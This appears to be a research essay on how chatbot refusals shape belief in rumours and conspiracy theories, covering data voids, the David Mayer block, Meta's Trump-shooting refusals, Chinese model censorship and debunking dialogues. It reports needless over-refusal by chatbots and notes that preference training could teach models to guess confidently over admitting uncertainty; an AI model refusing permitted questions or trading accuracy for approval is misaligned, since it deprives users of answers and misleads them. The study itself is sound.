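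There is some evidence against the prediction about distrust. People with a strong conspiracy mentality did not reliably react more than others to the blacked-out passages in the Flight 800 documents. General suspicion may therefore matter less than a user's opinion of the company whose chatbot refused her. An experiment could test this by measuring both before participants ask a chatbot any questions.

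## Where refused users look next

A refusal can also change a belief indirectly, through what the user reads next. The woman who asked whether Trump staged the shooting still has no answer, so she may search for one or ask on a forum. What she finds there may change her belief much more than the refusal did, even if the refusal neither annoyed her nor made her suspicious.

The size of this effect depends on how many refused users keep looking and on what they find. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss a false rumour with 1,000 people, and 600 of them drop the question. Of the 400 who search, 300 find good reporting and become 10 points less sure of the rumour, while 100 find mostly its supporters' pages and become 10 points surer. Average belief across the 1,000 falls by 2 points. If an answer from the chatbot would have lowered everyone's belief by 10 points, the refusal has prevented most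 of that correction and left 100 people more convinced than they were. These numbers are invented, but they show how refusals can strengthen some users' belief in a rumour even when average belief falls.

### What a search turns up

Searching does not reliably correct a false belief. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people judged whether recent news stories were true, and some were encouraged to search online first. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, the sample was 3,006 people, and those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true. This is a relative increase, so if 30 people in 100 would otherwise have believed the story, about 36 would after searching. Repeats of the experiment gave consistent results.

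The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching consistently raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but not consistently in true stories from mainstream ones. Searching therefore seems to have made people more likely to believe low-quality sources, whether or not their stories were true. However, nobody in these experiments had just been refused an answer, and people who search on their own may do so differently from people asked to search by researchers.

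One reason for poor results is a data void, which *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines as a search term for which relevant pages are scarce, missing or deeply problematic. Millions of pages mention basketball, so a bad one is unlikely to reach the top of the results. But if only the supporters of a fringe claim use a certain phrase, nearly every page containing it will be theirs. Less than 3% of queries on Microsoft's search engine Bing lead to a second page of results.

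The woman's results therefore depend heavily on how she words her search. Searching for Trump's name and the date of the shooting will probably bring up news reports, but copying a phrase from the post that made her suspicious may bring up more posts like it. Promoters of fringe ideas exploit this. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd describes people who built up material around new terms "as if inviting people to come down the rabbit hole with them".

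The best-known case is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. He wrote in his manifesto that he had searched Google for a phrase about crimes by Black people against white people, and that the first site he found belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Golebiewski and boyd explain that almost nobody outside such circles made websites using that phrase. Roof then wondered how the news could have ignored the murders he was reading about, and inferred from the lack of coverage that they were being covered up. His own account of his conversion is poor evidence of what caused it, but it shows how a void can lead someone to a false claim and also make the claim look suppressed.

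Voids also open just after a shocking event, when people search for a name that hardly anyone had looked up before. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in the small town of Sutherland Springs, Texas. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were working to link the town and the gunman to Antifa, the loose left-wing movement. Newsweek reported that far-right media were blaming Antifa, but search pages cut the headline short, so the headline itself appeared to blame Antifa.

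This finding is awkward for companies whose chatbots refuse to discuss breaking news. They refuse because reliable information is scarce, but that scarcity also makes search results easy to manipulate. Replies that redirect users to a search engine, as Gemini's stock reply does, could send them there when the results are least trustworthy. For an event as heavily reported as the attempt on Trump's life, general searches would soon have turned up good journalism, and the risk would have come mainly from searches for the narrower phrases that believers used.

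Most searches probably would not land a refused user in a data void. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) examined the warnings that Google used to place above low-quality results. The warnings appeared on 0.02% of the sampled queries, and the researchers identified up to 50 times as many data voids as warnings, so voids made up roughly 1% of the sample at most. Only about 0.3% of the voids carried a warning.

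Golebiewski and boyd argue that search companies cannot fix data voids by removing bad pages, because new ones will replace them unless better content fills the gap. After the Charleston murders, journalists wrote about the phrase Roof had searched for, and the results became more varied. White nationalists then moved to a new phrase. The same argument counts against refusals, which remove one possible source of good information without replacing it.

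### The David Mayer block

One refusal led to a suspicion that nobody seems to have had before. On 26 November 2024, a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT would not say the name "David Mayer", and by the following weekend many people were trying it. A news report collected by the AI Incident Database describes ChatGPT starting to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then deleting its answer and showing the message "I'm unable to produce a response." The chat then ended. Users tried many ways to get ChatGPT to say the name, but kept getting the error.

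Nobody knew which David Mayer was meant. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* counted five threads about the name on the Reddit forum r/conspiracy. Many posters there thought the name referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family that antisemites have long told conspiracy stories about.

Other users had more ordinary explanations. While OpenAI was still silent, Tangermann's *ChatGPT Crashes If You Mention the Name “David Mayer”* reported theories that people had used European privacy law to have their names removed and that a Chechen militant had once used the name as an alias. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reported that the alias had disrupted the travel, bank transactions and letters of a real David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether the professor had any connection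 with the block.

Users found other names that ended a chat, including two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a filter that stopped the model's output before users could see it. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first person whose name was filtered. He had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. Turley had also complained of a false accusation.

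OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. On Tuesday 3 December, a week after the Reddit post, the company told the Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". By then ChatGPT could say "David Mayer" again, but the other names still ended the chat. When The New York Times asked ChatGPT about the episode, it said it was not sure what had happened and that it could normally mention any name, as long as the matter was not harmful or private. ChatGPT could not reliably explain the errors because a filter had caused them.

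The episode shows that a filter can create a suspicion where there was none. Before the block, hardly anyone had a reason to connect a David Mayer with OpenAI. The refusal was very selective, since ChatGPT would discuss almost any other name, and the error message contained no reason. For most of that week, anyone who searched for an explanation would have found mainly other people's guesses.

Five threads cannot show how many people believed the Rothschild theory, or for how long. Five is a small number on a forum where people go to discuss such theories, and some posters may have been joking. Many probably already believed stories about the Rothschilds and were fitting a new event into them. No one recorded whether the theory faded after OpenAI explained itself.

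According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, one of the site's readers had pointed out the earlier block on Brian Hood's name about a year and a half before, but it had attracted little notice. Hood's threat to sue was public, so anyone who met the block could find an innocent explanation. But the block may have drawn less attention only because few people outside Australia had any reason to type his name.

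### Meta's silence about the Trump shooting

The Meta chatbot's refusals in July 2024 were deliberate. Unlike OpenAI's filter, which created a mystery, they concerned a subject about which conspiracy theories were already spreading.

Kaplan published Meta's explanation 17 days after the shooting. By then Meta had changed the chatbot's replies, and Kaplan admitted that "we should have done this sooner". A refusal based on early confusion loses its justification as the facts come in. If a company leaves it in place, later users will find that the chatbot still won't discuss what has been widely reported, and they will take the honest reason for the refusal as an excuse.

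Another mistake made matters worse. Fact-checkers had correctly labelled a doctored photograph in which the Secret Service agents around Trump appeared to be smiling. Meta's software then put the same label on the genuine photograph because the two were nearly identical. Kaplan denied that bias had caused either problem but accepted that they could give people that impression.

A user who gave up on Meta's chatbot and turned to Google might have found something similar there. Fox News' *Trump says Mark Zuckerberg called to apologize about photo of assassination attempt* reports Trump's complaint that Google's autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a query, left out the shooting. Autocomplete suggestions come mainly from what other people have searched for, though search engines restrict them on some subjects. Someone who already suspected a cover-up could have counted the refusal, the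 label and the missing suggestion as three pieces of evidence. Kaplan's account, however, gives Meta's two failures separate, ordinary causes.

Kaplan's account is the company's own version of events, and it includes no figures on how many users got the refusal or what they did afterwards.

### When the suspicion is correct

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters in and around Beijing's Tiananmen Square, and the government has suppressed discussion of it ever since. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) treats the killings as a subject Chinese models are likely to refuse to discuss. A user who gets such a refusal would be right to conclude that someone wants the subject hidden.

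She can also check her conclusion, because the rules are public. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes regulations that took effect in August 2023. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service to the public, and officials audit how models respond to politically sensitive questions.

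Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took some of the questions from Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No non-Chinese model refused more than 3% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution cannot explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the regulations took effect. Pan and Xu warn that this kind of comparison cannot prove that the regulations caused the refusals.

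Some of the replies were worse than refusals because they were false, and a user who believes a false answer has no reason to keep looking. After a refusal, she at least knows that her question is still open. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

The wording of a refusal may not reveal whether the cause is censorship or a fault. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 politically sensitive topics, and some requests produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk". To a user, this result of political control would look much like the David Mayer error, which was a mistake. Lack of knowledge is another possible innocent cause. In some of the refusals that *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025)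 counted on questions about political figures, the model said it did not know who the person was.

Users can learn more about why a model refuses by comparing its responses to similar requests than by studying the wording of a refusal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models the same political requests and changed only the country. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or imaginary country. They also resisted helping people to organise, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. General caution would do little to explain why they treated China differently. Users rarely make such comparisons, and they cannot easily pool what they notice. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who receives a refusal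 sees it. The David Mayer block became public because anyone could reproduce it in seconds.

A more ambiguous case arose in August 2026. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, summarises research in which leading American models often refused to criticise Xi Jinping and other authoritarian leaders but readily criticised the leaders of democracies. A user who noticed the difference might suspect that Beijing had manipulated the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the evidence did not show that Beijing had done so deliberately, and that the bias more likely came from training data shaped by China's controls on information. The user would be right that censorship had affected the reply but probably wrong about Beijing manipulating the companies.

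These studies of models record what chatbots wrote. They don't show whether a chatbot's refusal to discuss Tiananmen makes people more curious about it, or whether they go on to find out what happened.

### Whether people go looking

Two large field studies in China tested how people respond to censorship, and at first sight they disagree.

The Chinese government blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after mass protests began in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, tracked what Instagram's users in China did next. About 53% kept using it, which required software that gets past the national firewall. One such app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. By a rough estimate, 8 to 16 million people got past the firewall to stay on Instagram.

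Once they had the software, they could also reach other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. The new users mostly followed entertainers and sports stars, but within about a day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics as often as established users. Blocked pages on the Chinese-language Wikipedia got about 160,000 more views than in the week before, with large rises for pages on the 1989 crackdown and on Chinese leaders. The Wikipedia figures include readers outside China, but the pattern closely matched the data from inside the country.

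Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect and distinguish it from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. Interest in Instagram did not grow, and nearly half its users left. People wanted their photographs back and came across politics as a result, which required no anger or suspicion.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found much less interest in censored information. Starting in late 2015, they gave randomly chosen students at two Beijing universities 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet. Only 55% of the students given access alone activated it, whereas 86% of students who won a free video-streaming account activated that within a week. Fewer than 5% of active users of the uncensored internet regularly read foreign news.

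Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read it. For two months they sent newsletters introducing foreign news sites, with little effect. For another two, they paid US$2.50 for each correct answer to quizzes based on the Chinese edition of The New York Times. Reading time rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. By the end, about 23% of these students paid to keep their access. The group knew more about censored events and had become more sceptical of the government. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that their trust in the government was 21% lower than that of students without access.

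The two findings are compatible because the two groups had lost different things. Instagram's users lost something they used every day and could not easily replace, and those who had been most active on it were the most likely to stay. Most of the students had never read foreign news, so they didn't miss it. Chen and Yang also excluded from the random assignment the 331 students (about 18% of the total) who already had tools to get past the firewall and were presumably the most interested in foreign news. When some of the students noticed in April 2016 that the government had blocked The Economist, they spent significantly more time reading it. Noticing a block can evidently prompt people to look for what was blocked, even when years of less noticeable censorship have not.

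A refused chatbot user falls somewhere between the two groups. She has shown some interest by asking, which most of the students never did, but she has lost one answer, not a daily habit. Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when censorship is sudden, the censored thing is hard to replace and people are unlikely to be punished for getting round it. A refusal can be sudden, and in most countries nobody will punish her for searching. But a single answer is easy to replace, so she has little need to move to an unfamiliar service where she might come across other fringe material. She is more likely to come across it if a chatbot she relies on starts refusing a whole subject she cares about and she settles on a forum or a less careful chatbot instead.

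The studies also suggest that many people who ask out of idle curiosity will stop looking after a refusal. If the rumour is false, they miss a correction but never reach the pages that might have made them more confident in it. The people who keep looking are probably those who care most, and they are also the most likely to know the phrases that lead into a data void.

Yang drew a practical lesson in an interview with the American Economic Association: "We need to tell people where to look." A chatbot that declines to answer could do this by naming a particular reliable source, which would be less risky than sending the user to a search engine. But the newsletters told the students where to look, and hardly any of them did until they were offered money. A refused user may be more willing than the students were to follow a link, because she has already asked the question.

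## How users rate different kinds of refusal

In most experiments on chatbot refusals, participants rate how much they liked the refusals. Wester and colleagues compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about requests that a language model cannot fulfil and one about requests that policy restricts. The styles were a bare refusal, used as the baseline, and factual, diverting and opinionated refusals. Participants found the bare refusals the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style, which is the closest of the four to a redirection.

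### Bare refusals and partial answers

Zheng and colleagues also tested partial answers. Their 480 American participants each used four chatbots and asked each one two ready-made questions, which produced 3,840 rated replies. The questions sounded neutral, but participants were given a role to play when asking them. Someone asking "How do vaccines work?" might play a medical student working on an assignment, or a speechwriter planning to claim falsely that vaccines don't work.

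GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. Each participant got four full answers and four refusals, one of each kind, and rated every reply from 1 to 7 straight away. The regression results work out to these averages:

| Average rating (1–7) | Full answer | Partial answer | Explained refusal | Redirection | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.38 | 3.96 | 2.30 | 2.59 | 1.70 |
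| Satisfaction | 5.52 | 4.11 | 2.84 | 2.78 | 2.07 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | 5.49 | 4.28 | 3.30 | 3.24 | 2.51 |
| Ethical appropriateness | 5.96 | 5.34 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.60 |
| Transparency | 5.35 | 4.41 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 2.72 |
| Frustration | 2.30 | 3.41 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.15 |
| Disturbance | 1.88 | 2.14 | 3.08 | 2.98 | 3.46 |

Users rated bare refusals worst on all seven measures. Compared with a full answer, a bare refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and a partial answer lowered it by 1.41. On every measure, a partial answer had less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal. Explained refusals and redirections fell in between. The two frustrated users almost equally, but the chatbot seemed more transparent when it gave a reason.

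Participants rated the partial answers at least as transparent as refusals that openly gave a reason, even though the partial answers gave no sign that anything was missing. They were rating how transparent the chatbot seemed about what it chose to disclose, and many evidently didn't realise that it had held anything back, which may explain the high ratings.

Participants also rated full answers highest for ethical appropriateness, although half of those answers went to people playing someone with harmful intentions. The role made almost no difference to the ratings overall. The best predictor of the ratings was whether the reply matched what participants thought the chatbot should disclose. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so a general dislike of a reply could have lowered all their ratings of it.

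Because participants were role-playing, the study is a poor guide to belief. Pretending to write an anti-vaccine speech is different from fearing vaccines, and Zheng and colleagues could not check whether people stayed in their roles. One of the four chatbots dealt with false information, but its questions were about subjects such as inflation, a balanced diet and theories of alien life, and none were about whether a rumour was true.

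Chatbots seldom give partial answers, and their training may discourage such answers. Companies often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second program that scores its replies. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, which often ranked partial answers lowest among the types of refusal.

### Which reasons people mind

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied people asking their own questions on Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, sees replies from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Pasch kept the 49,938 comparisons in which the visitor made only one request, so that each vote reflected the models' first replies.

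Pasch sorted refusals into ethical ones, which cite safety, law or morality, and technical ones, which cite a lack of ability or information. A disclaimer mentions one of these problems but still attempts the task. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, then trained a language model to classify the rest. In a test, the model chose the right category 88% of the time.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
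|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

When one model answered normally and the other refused on ethical grounds, visitors preferred the refusal only 4% of the time. After Pasch adjusted for which models were being compared, how long the replies were and how closely they matched the request, an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

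Users may rate ethical refusals lower than technical ones partly because some ethical refusals give no reason. Pasch's own example is a reply to someone who asks how to hack a computer: "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." The reply doesn't explain the refusal, and it counts as ethical because of what the user asked for. Longer ethical refusals did better, which fits this explanation, while length made no significant difference to technical ones. People may also resent moral objections more than admissions of inability, and Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement on the user.

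The two kinds of refusal also responded to different requests. Someone who asks for the current price of gold may already know that the model has no live data, and so accept a technical refusal as honest. A claim of inability is less convincing when the chatbot discusses everything else about a subject. Google's and Meta's chatbots cited their own unreliability when they declined to discuss politics or the shooting. The Arena votes don't show whether people who suspect a cover-up believe that excuse.

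Many of the refusals in the Arena seem to have been unnecessary. Pasch ran the requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged as harmful only 30% of those that models had refused on ethical grounds. The others included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Visitors preferred the refusal somewhat more often when the request was flagged, but still only 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest.

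Arena votes overstate how much a refusal would bother an ordinary user, who sees only one reply, because Arena visitors can see that another model answered. The votes also don't show why someone preferred a reply or whether they believed it.

Disclaimers did much better than refusals but still lost to ordinary answers more often than they won. A chatbot using a disclaimer could warn the woman that early reports of the shooting may be wrong, then tell her what investigators have established.

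### Occasional and frequent refusals

Explaining a refusal may stop helping if the chatbot keeps refusing. In February 2026, Nahar and colleagues recruited 599 Americans and showed each one 18 questions with a chatbot's replies. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw 2, and two saw 4. Half of the remaining replies were true and half were false. Within each pair of groups, one saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", or nearly identical words, and the other also saw a reason, which was either a lack of relevant information or conflicting information.

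People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Their average ratings of the refusals were:

| How often the chatbot refused | Bare refusal | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 replies in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 replies in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when refusals were rare but by only 0.18 points when they were more frequent, and the smaller rise could easily have been due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but Nahar and colleagues did not establish its cause. In the groups with four refusals, each reason appeared twice, so it may have sounded formulaic the second time. People may also forgive an occasional gap in a chatbot's knowledge but see four as a sign of incompetence.

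Even the best result, 1.91, is close to the bottom of the scale. Four refusals in 18 is 22%, about half the rate at which Gemini seems to have refused questions about conspiracy theories in the 2024 audit. If the finding applies to those refusals, Gemini's explanation that Google was still improving its handling of politics probably did little for users who kept asking.

Although participants were dissatisfied with individual refusals, the five groups did not differ significantly in how they later rated the chatbot as a whole on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy, useful and likable. The exception was people with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the chatbots that did. They were also worse at telling its true answers from its false ones, so the users who most want a chatbot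 to answer may also be the most likely to be misled by a false answer.

Nahar and colleagues used only uncontroversial topics, and the reasons given for refusing all concerned problems with the evidence, never a company rule against answering. If the topic were a political rumour, users might see a pattern in four refusals, and a believer might take "I found conflicting information" as an admission that the official account is in doubt.

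### Satisfaction with false answers

In every group that saw refusals, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Satisfaction averaged 3.38 in the group with no refusals, and true answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones. False answers must therefore have scored roughly 3.0, compared with 1.2 for a bare refusal.

People preferred the false answers to refusals even though they rated them as clearly less accurate than true ones, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. On average, the false answers still scored around 3.1 for accuracy, slightly above the midpoint, so many participants must have at least half believed them. The refusals left people less satisfied but gave them nothing false to believe, so a company that chose between the two based on satisfaction would choose the one that misleads people.

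Nahar and colleagues warn that training can lead to the same mistake. Companies use people's preferences to choose which replies a model learns to produce, so a model could learn that guessing earns more approval than answering "I don't know."

Participants also did not trust the chatbot's other answers more after it refused a question. They saw a refusal as a sign of uncertainty about that one question, and did not conclude that the chatbot was more careful in general.

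### What nobody has measured

None of these four studies measured whether people believed a disputed claim more after a refusal, or whether they thought someone was suppressing the truth. Nahar and colleagues came closest, because they asked people how accurate each answer was. But a refusal contains no answer to rate, so after refusals they asked only how satisfied people were and how confident the chatbot seemed. It would have been informative to also ask people what they thought the right answer was, because the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

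No other published study appears to have tested this directly either, but several recent experiments measure something close to it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recorded people's positions before and after they read replies that varied in detail and confidence. In 21% of cases people switched to the AI's side, in 22% their belief didn't change, and in 19% they moved away from the AI's position, sometimes when it had agreed with them. People often misjudged which side the AI was on, which may explain some of these shifts away. If so many people move away from a reply that takes a clear position, some will become surer of a rumour after a refusal whether or not the refusal caused it.

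*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) also measured reactance in chatbot users. People whose chatbot held to its own position reported more reactance than those whose chatbot adapted to theirs (2.75 versus 2.09). Compliments from the chatbot made no significant difference. Like the chatbots in *Polite But Boring?*, this one took a position and did not refuse anything.

### Why frustration is a weak stand-in for belief

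There is no direct test of which refusals strengthen beliefs most, and frustration ratings can't substitute for one, partly because they measure more than reactance. Zheng and colleagues told participants to consider whether they felt blocked from a goal, disappointed by how useful the reply was, or annoyed at not getting what they had asked for. Feeling blocked is close to reactance, but disappointment isn't, since someone who gets no help with a joke can be very disappointed without having any belief at stake.

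Even anger predicts resistance only weakly. Li and Shi found a correlation of −.23 between anger and being persuaded, which means that anger accounted for about 5% (the square of −.23) of the variation in how far people were persuaded. Frustration with a refusal is a rougher measure than anger and probably predicts even less.

Users can also rate a refusal highly even when it makes them suspicious or fails to correct a false belief. The woman might give a polite redirection a high rating and still conclude that Google has something to hide, or go on thinking that Trump probably staged the shooting.

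In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot made false statements, and participants then read a correction from the chatbot itself, an expert or a webpage. All three corrections lowered belief in the false statements about equally, but the chatbot kept more of its credibility when it corrected itself. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference in belief. Still, people's ratings of the chatbot alone would have suggested a larger difference between the corrections' effects on belief than the study found.

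But people's opinions of a chatbot sometimes do affect how much it changes their beliefs. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with a chatbot about a political or economic misconception they held. Some had first read a warning that the chatbot was biased against their party, which reduced its effect on the misconception by 28% but did not reverse it. General trust in AI fell much less, by 0.10 standard deviations even after the stronger of two warnings, so a company that tracked trust would have missed most of this effect.

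If Gemini's refusal to discuss the shooting convinced the woman that it favoured one side, she might learn less from its later answers on other political subjects. A frustration rating wouldn't reveal this, because a user could give the same rating whether she thinks the chatbot is useless or biased against her. Zheng and colleagues, Wester and colleagues, and Pasch did not ask about political bias.

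The timing of a rating also matters. In the survey reported in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), 53 chatbot users and mental health professionals judged the long-term effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term ones. The other studies collected ratings or votes immediately, when annoyance is probably strongest. Suspicion may take longer to develop, for instance if the user later reads that other people got the same refusal.

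### What a direct test would need

Debunking studies already use most of the design needed to test whether refusals strengthen beliefs. In the second study of *Just the Facts* (2026), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons and rated their belief. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a three-round conversation about the theory with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a single message answering their reasons, or a conversation on an unrelated subject such as firefighters. Everyone rated the belief again immediately afterwards. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compared similar groups, but with a page of fixed information in place of the single message.

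Adding a group that gets only a refusal would make this a test of both the strong claim and the missed correction. Participants would discuss their own beliefs, which avoids the problem of role-play.

*Just the Facts* also asked people beforehand whether they had met arguments against their belief and whether friends or family shared it. These questions would help show who loses most from a refusal, because someone who has never heard the case against a theory probably has more to gain from an answer than someone who has heard and rejected it.

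The test would have to measure each outcome separately. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* did this by measuring belief on a scale from 0 to 100 and asking other questions about trust in AI and how unbiased the chatbot had seemed. A study of refusals should also ask whether participants think someone is hiding the truth, and it should measure reactance. Otherwise it might find stronger belief without being able to tell whether anger or suspicion had caused it.

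It would also have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the standardised effect, for an 80% chance of detecting it:

people per group ≈ 16 / effect²

If a refusal had an effect of 0.15, the same as the black boxes on the Flight 800 documents, a study would need about 700 people per group to detect it. The groups in the study by Nahar and colleagues had about 120, enough to detect an effect of around 0.37 or more. Even if one of the existing studies had asked about belief, it might well have been too small to find an effect of the size the redaction experiments suggest. Measuring belief beforehand would reduce the number of people needed, because each person's final rating could be compared with their starting point.

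## What happens to the belief when the chatbot answers

A chatbot that refuses to answer misses a chance to correct the user only if an answer would have changed the user's mind. Psychologists long doubted that facts could do this, because they thought people held conspiracy theories to meet needs such as a sense of control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Two people may believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal can fail to address either person's reasons.

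They tested this with a debunking dialogue, a conversation in which a chatbot uses evidence to answer a person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. *Just the Facts* later reused this procedure. The participant describes her theory and her reasons, and a language model condenses them into one statement, which she rates from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The chatbot, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, then receives her reasons and her rating, with an instruction to talk her out of the theory. She and the chatbot exchange three rounds of messages over about eight minutes, and she rates the statement again. A randomly chosen control group chats about something unrelated.

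The dialogue lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not risen again two months later. The dialogues also worked on political theories, lowering belief in fraud in the 2020 presidential election by about 11 points. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their view of the world.

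The chatbot achieved this with largely accurate claims. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of those checked as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

These exact figures come from data that the researchers have since corrected. In June 2026, the journal Science published a warning about the paper. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that the public dataset contained faulty rows. In September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released a corrected dataset of 2,044 believers, in which belief still fell by about 20% and the effect lasted two months. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, who ran the redaction experiments, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced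 the result twice.

In later experiments, reported in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that the method also works on theories with centuries of prejudice behind them. This is relevant to the David Mayer block, during which users who got only an error message speculated about the Rothschilds.

### Answers about the attempt on Trump's life

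A chatbot can draw on decades of rebuttals when someone asks about the moon landing. But when the woman asked whether Trump staged the shooting, people may have known almost nothing about the gunman, which was Meta's reason for refusing to answer.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested debunking dialogues under these conditions, 3 to 11 days after the shooting. By then, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it. The main analysis covered 472 people who suspected some kind of conspiracy. Some discussed the suspected conspiracy with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for at least five rounds, some debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions, and some read a list of 15 facts about the shooting with links to news reports. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,042 people in September 2025,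 about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

| Event | Extra fall in belief after the dialogue, compared with the irrelevant chat | Extra fall, compared with the list of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Trump's life | 6.95 points | 5.60 points |
| Killing of Charlie Kirk | 7.48 points | 6.48 points |

Subtracting one column from the other suggests that the list of facts lowered belief by only about one point more than talking about pets did. Redirecting users to a general fact sheet may therefore recover little of the reduction in belief that is lost when a chatbot refuses.

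Because so little was known about the gunman in the Trump shooting, Gemini relied less on evidence than chatbots do when discussing older conspiracy theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, and that missing information is different from a cover-up. People became less sure there was a conspiracy, but did not clearly gain trust in the official explanation. Admitting that nobody knows the gunman's motive yet can evidently reduce belief in a conspiracy, so a lack of facts is a weaker reason to refuse than it seems.

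Google's own model could discuss the shooting within days. Four months later, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lighter model from the same family, gave its stock refusal when asked about it.

In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during or after the debunking dialogue, compared with 3 in the irrelevant-chat group and none in the fact-list group. The researchers counted them as not having changed their minds, so the averages account for the dropouts, but ordinary users can close a chatbot even more easily than paid participants can.

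### Which parts of an answer matter

The first study in *Just the Facts* changed one feature of the dialogue at a time, with 1,290 people who believed conspiracy theories of their own choosing. The main results were:

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard dialogue) | 10.9 points |
| They told the chatbot to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 points |
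| They told the chatbot to be as brief as possible | 13.8 points |
| They told participants it would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| They told the chatbot to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

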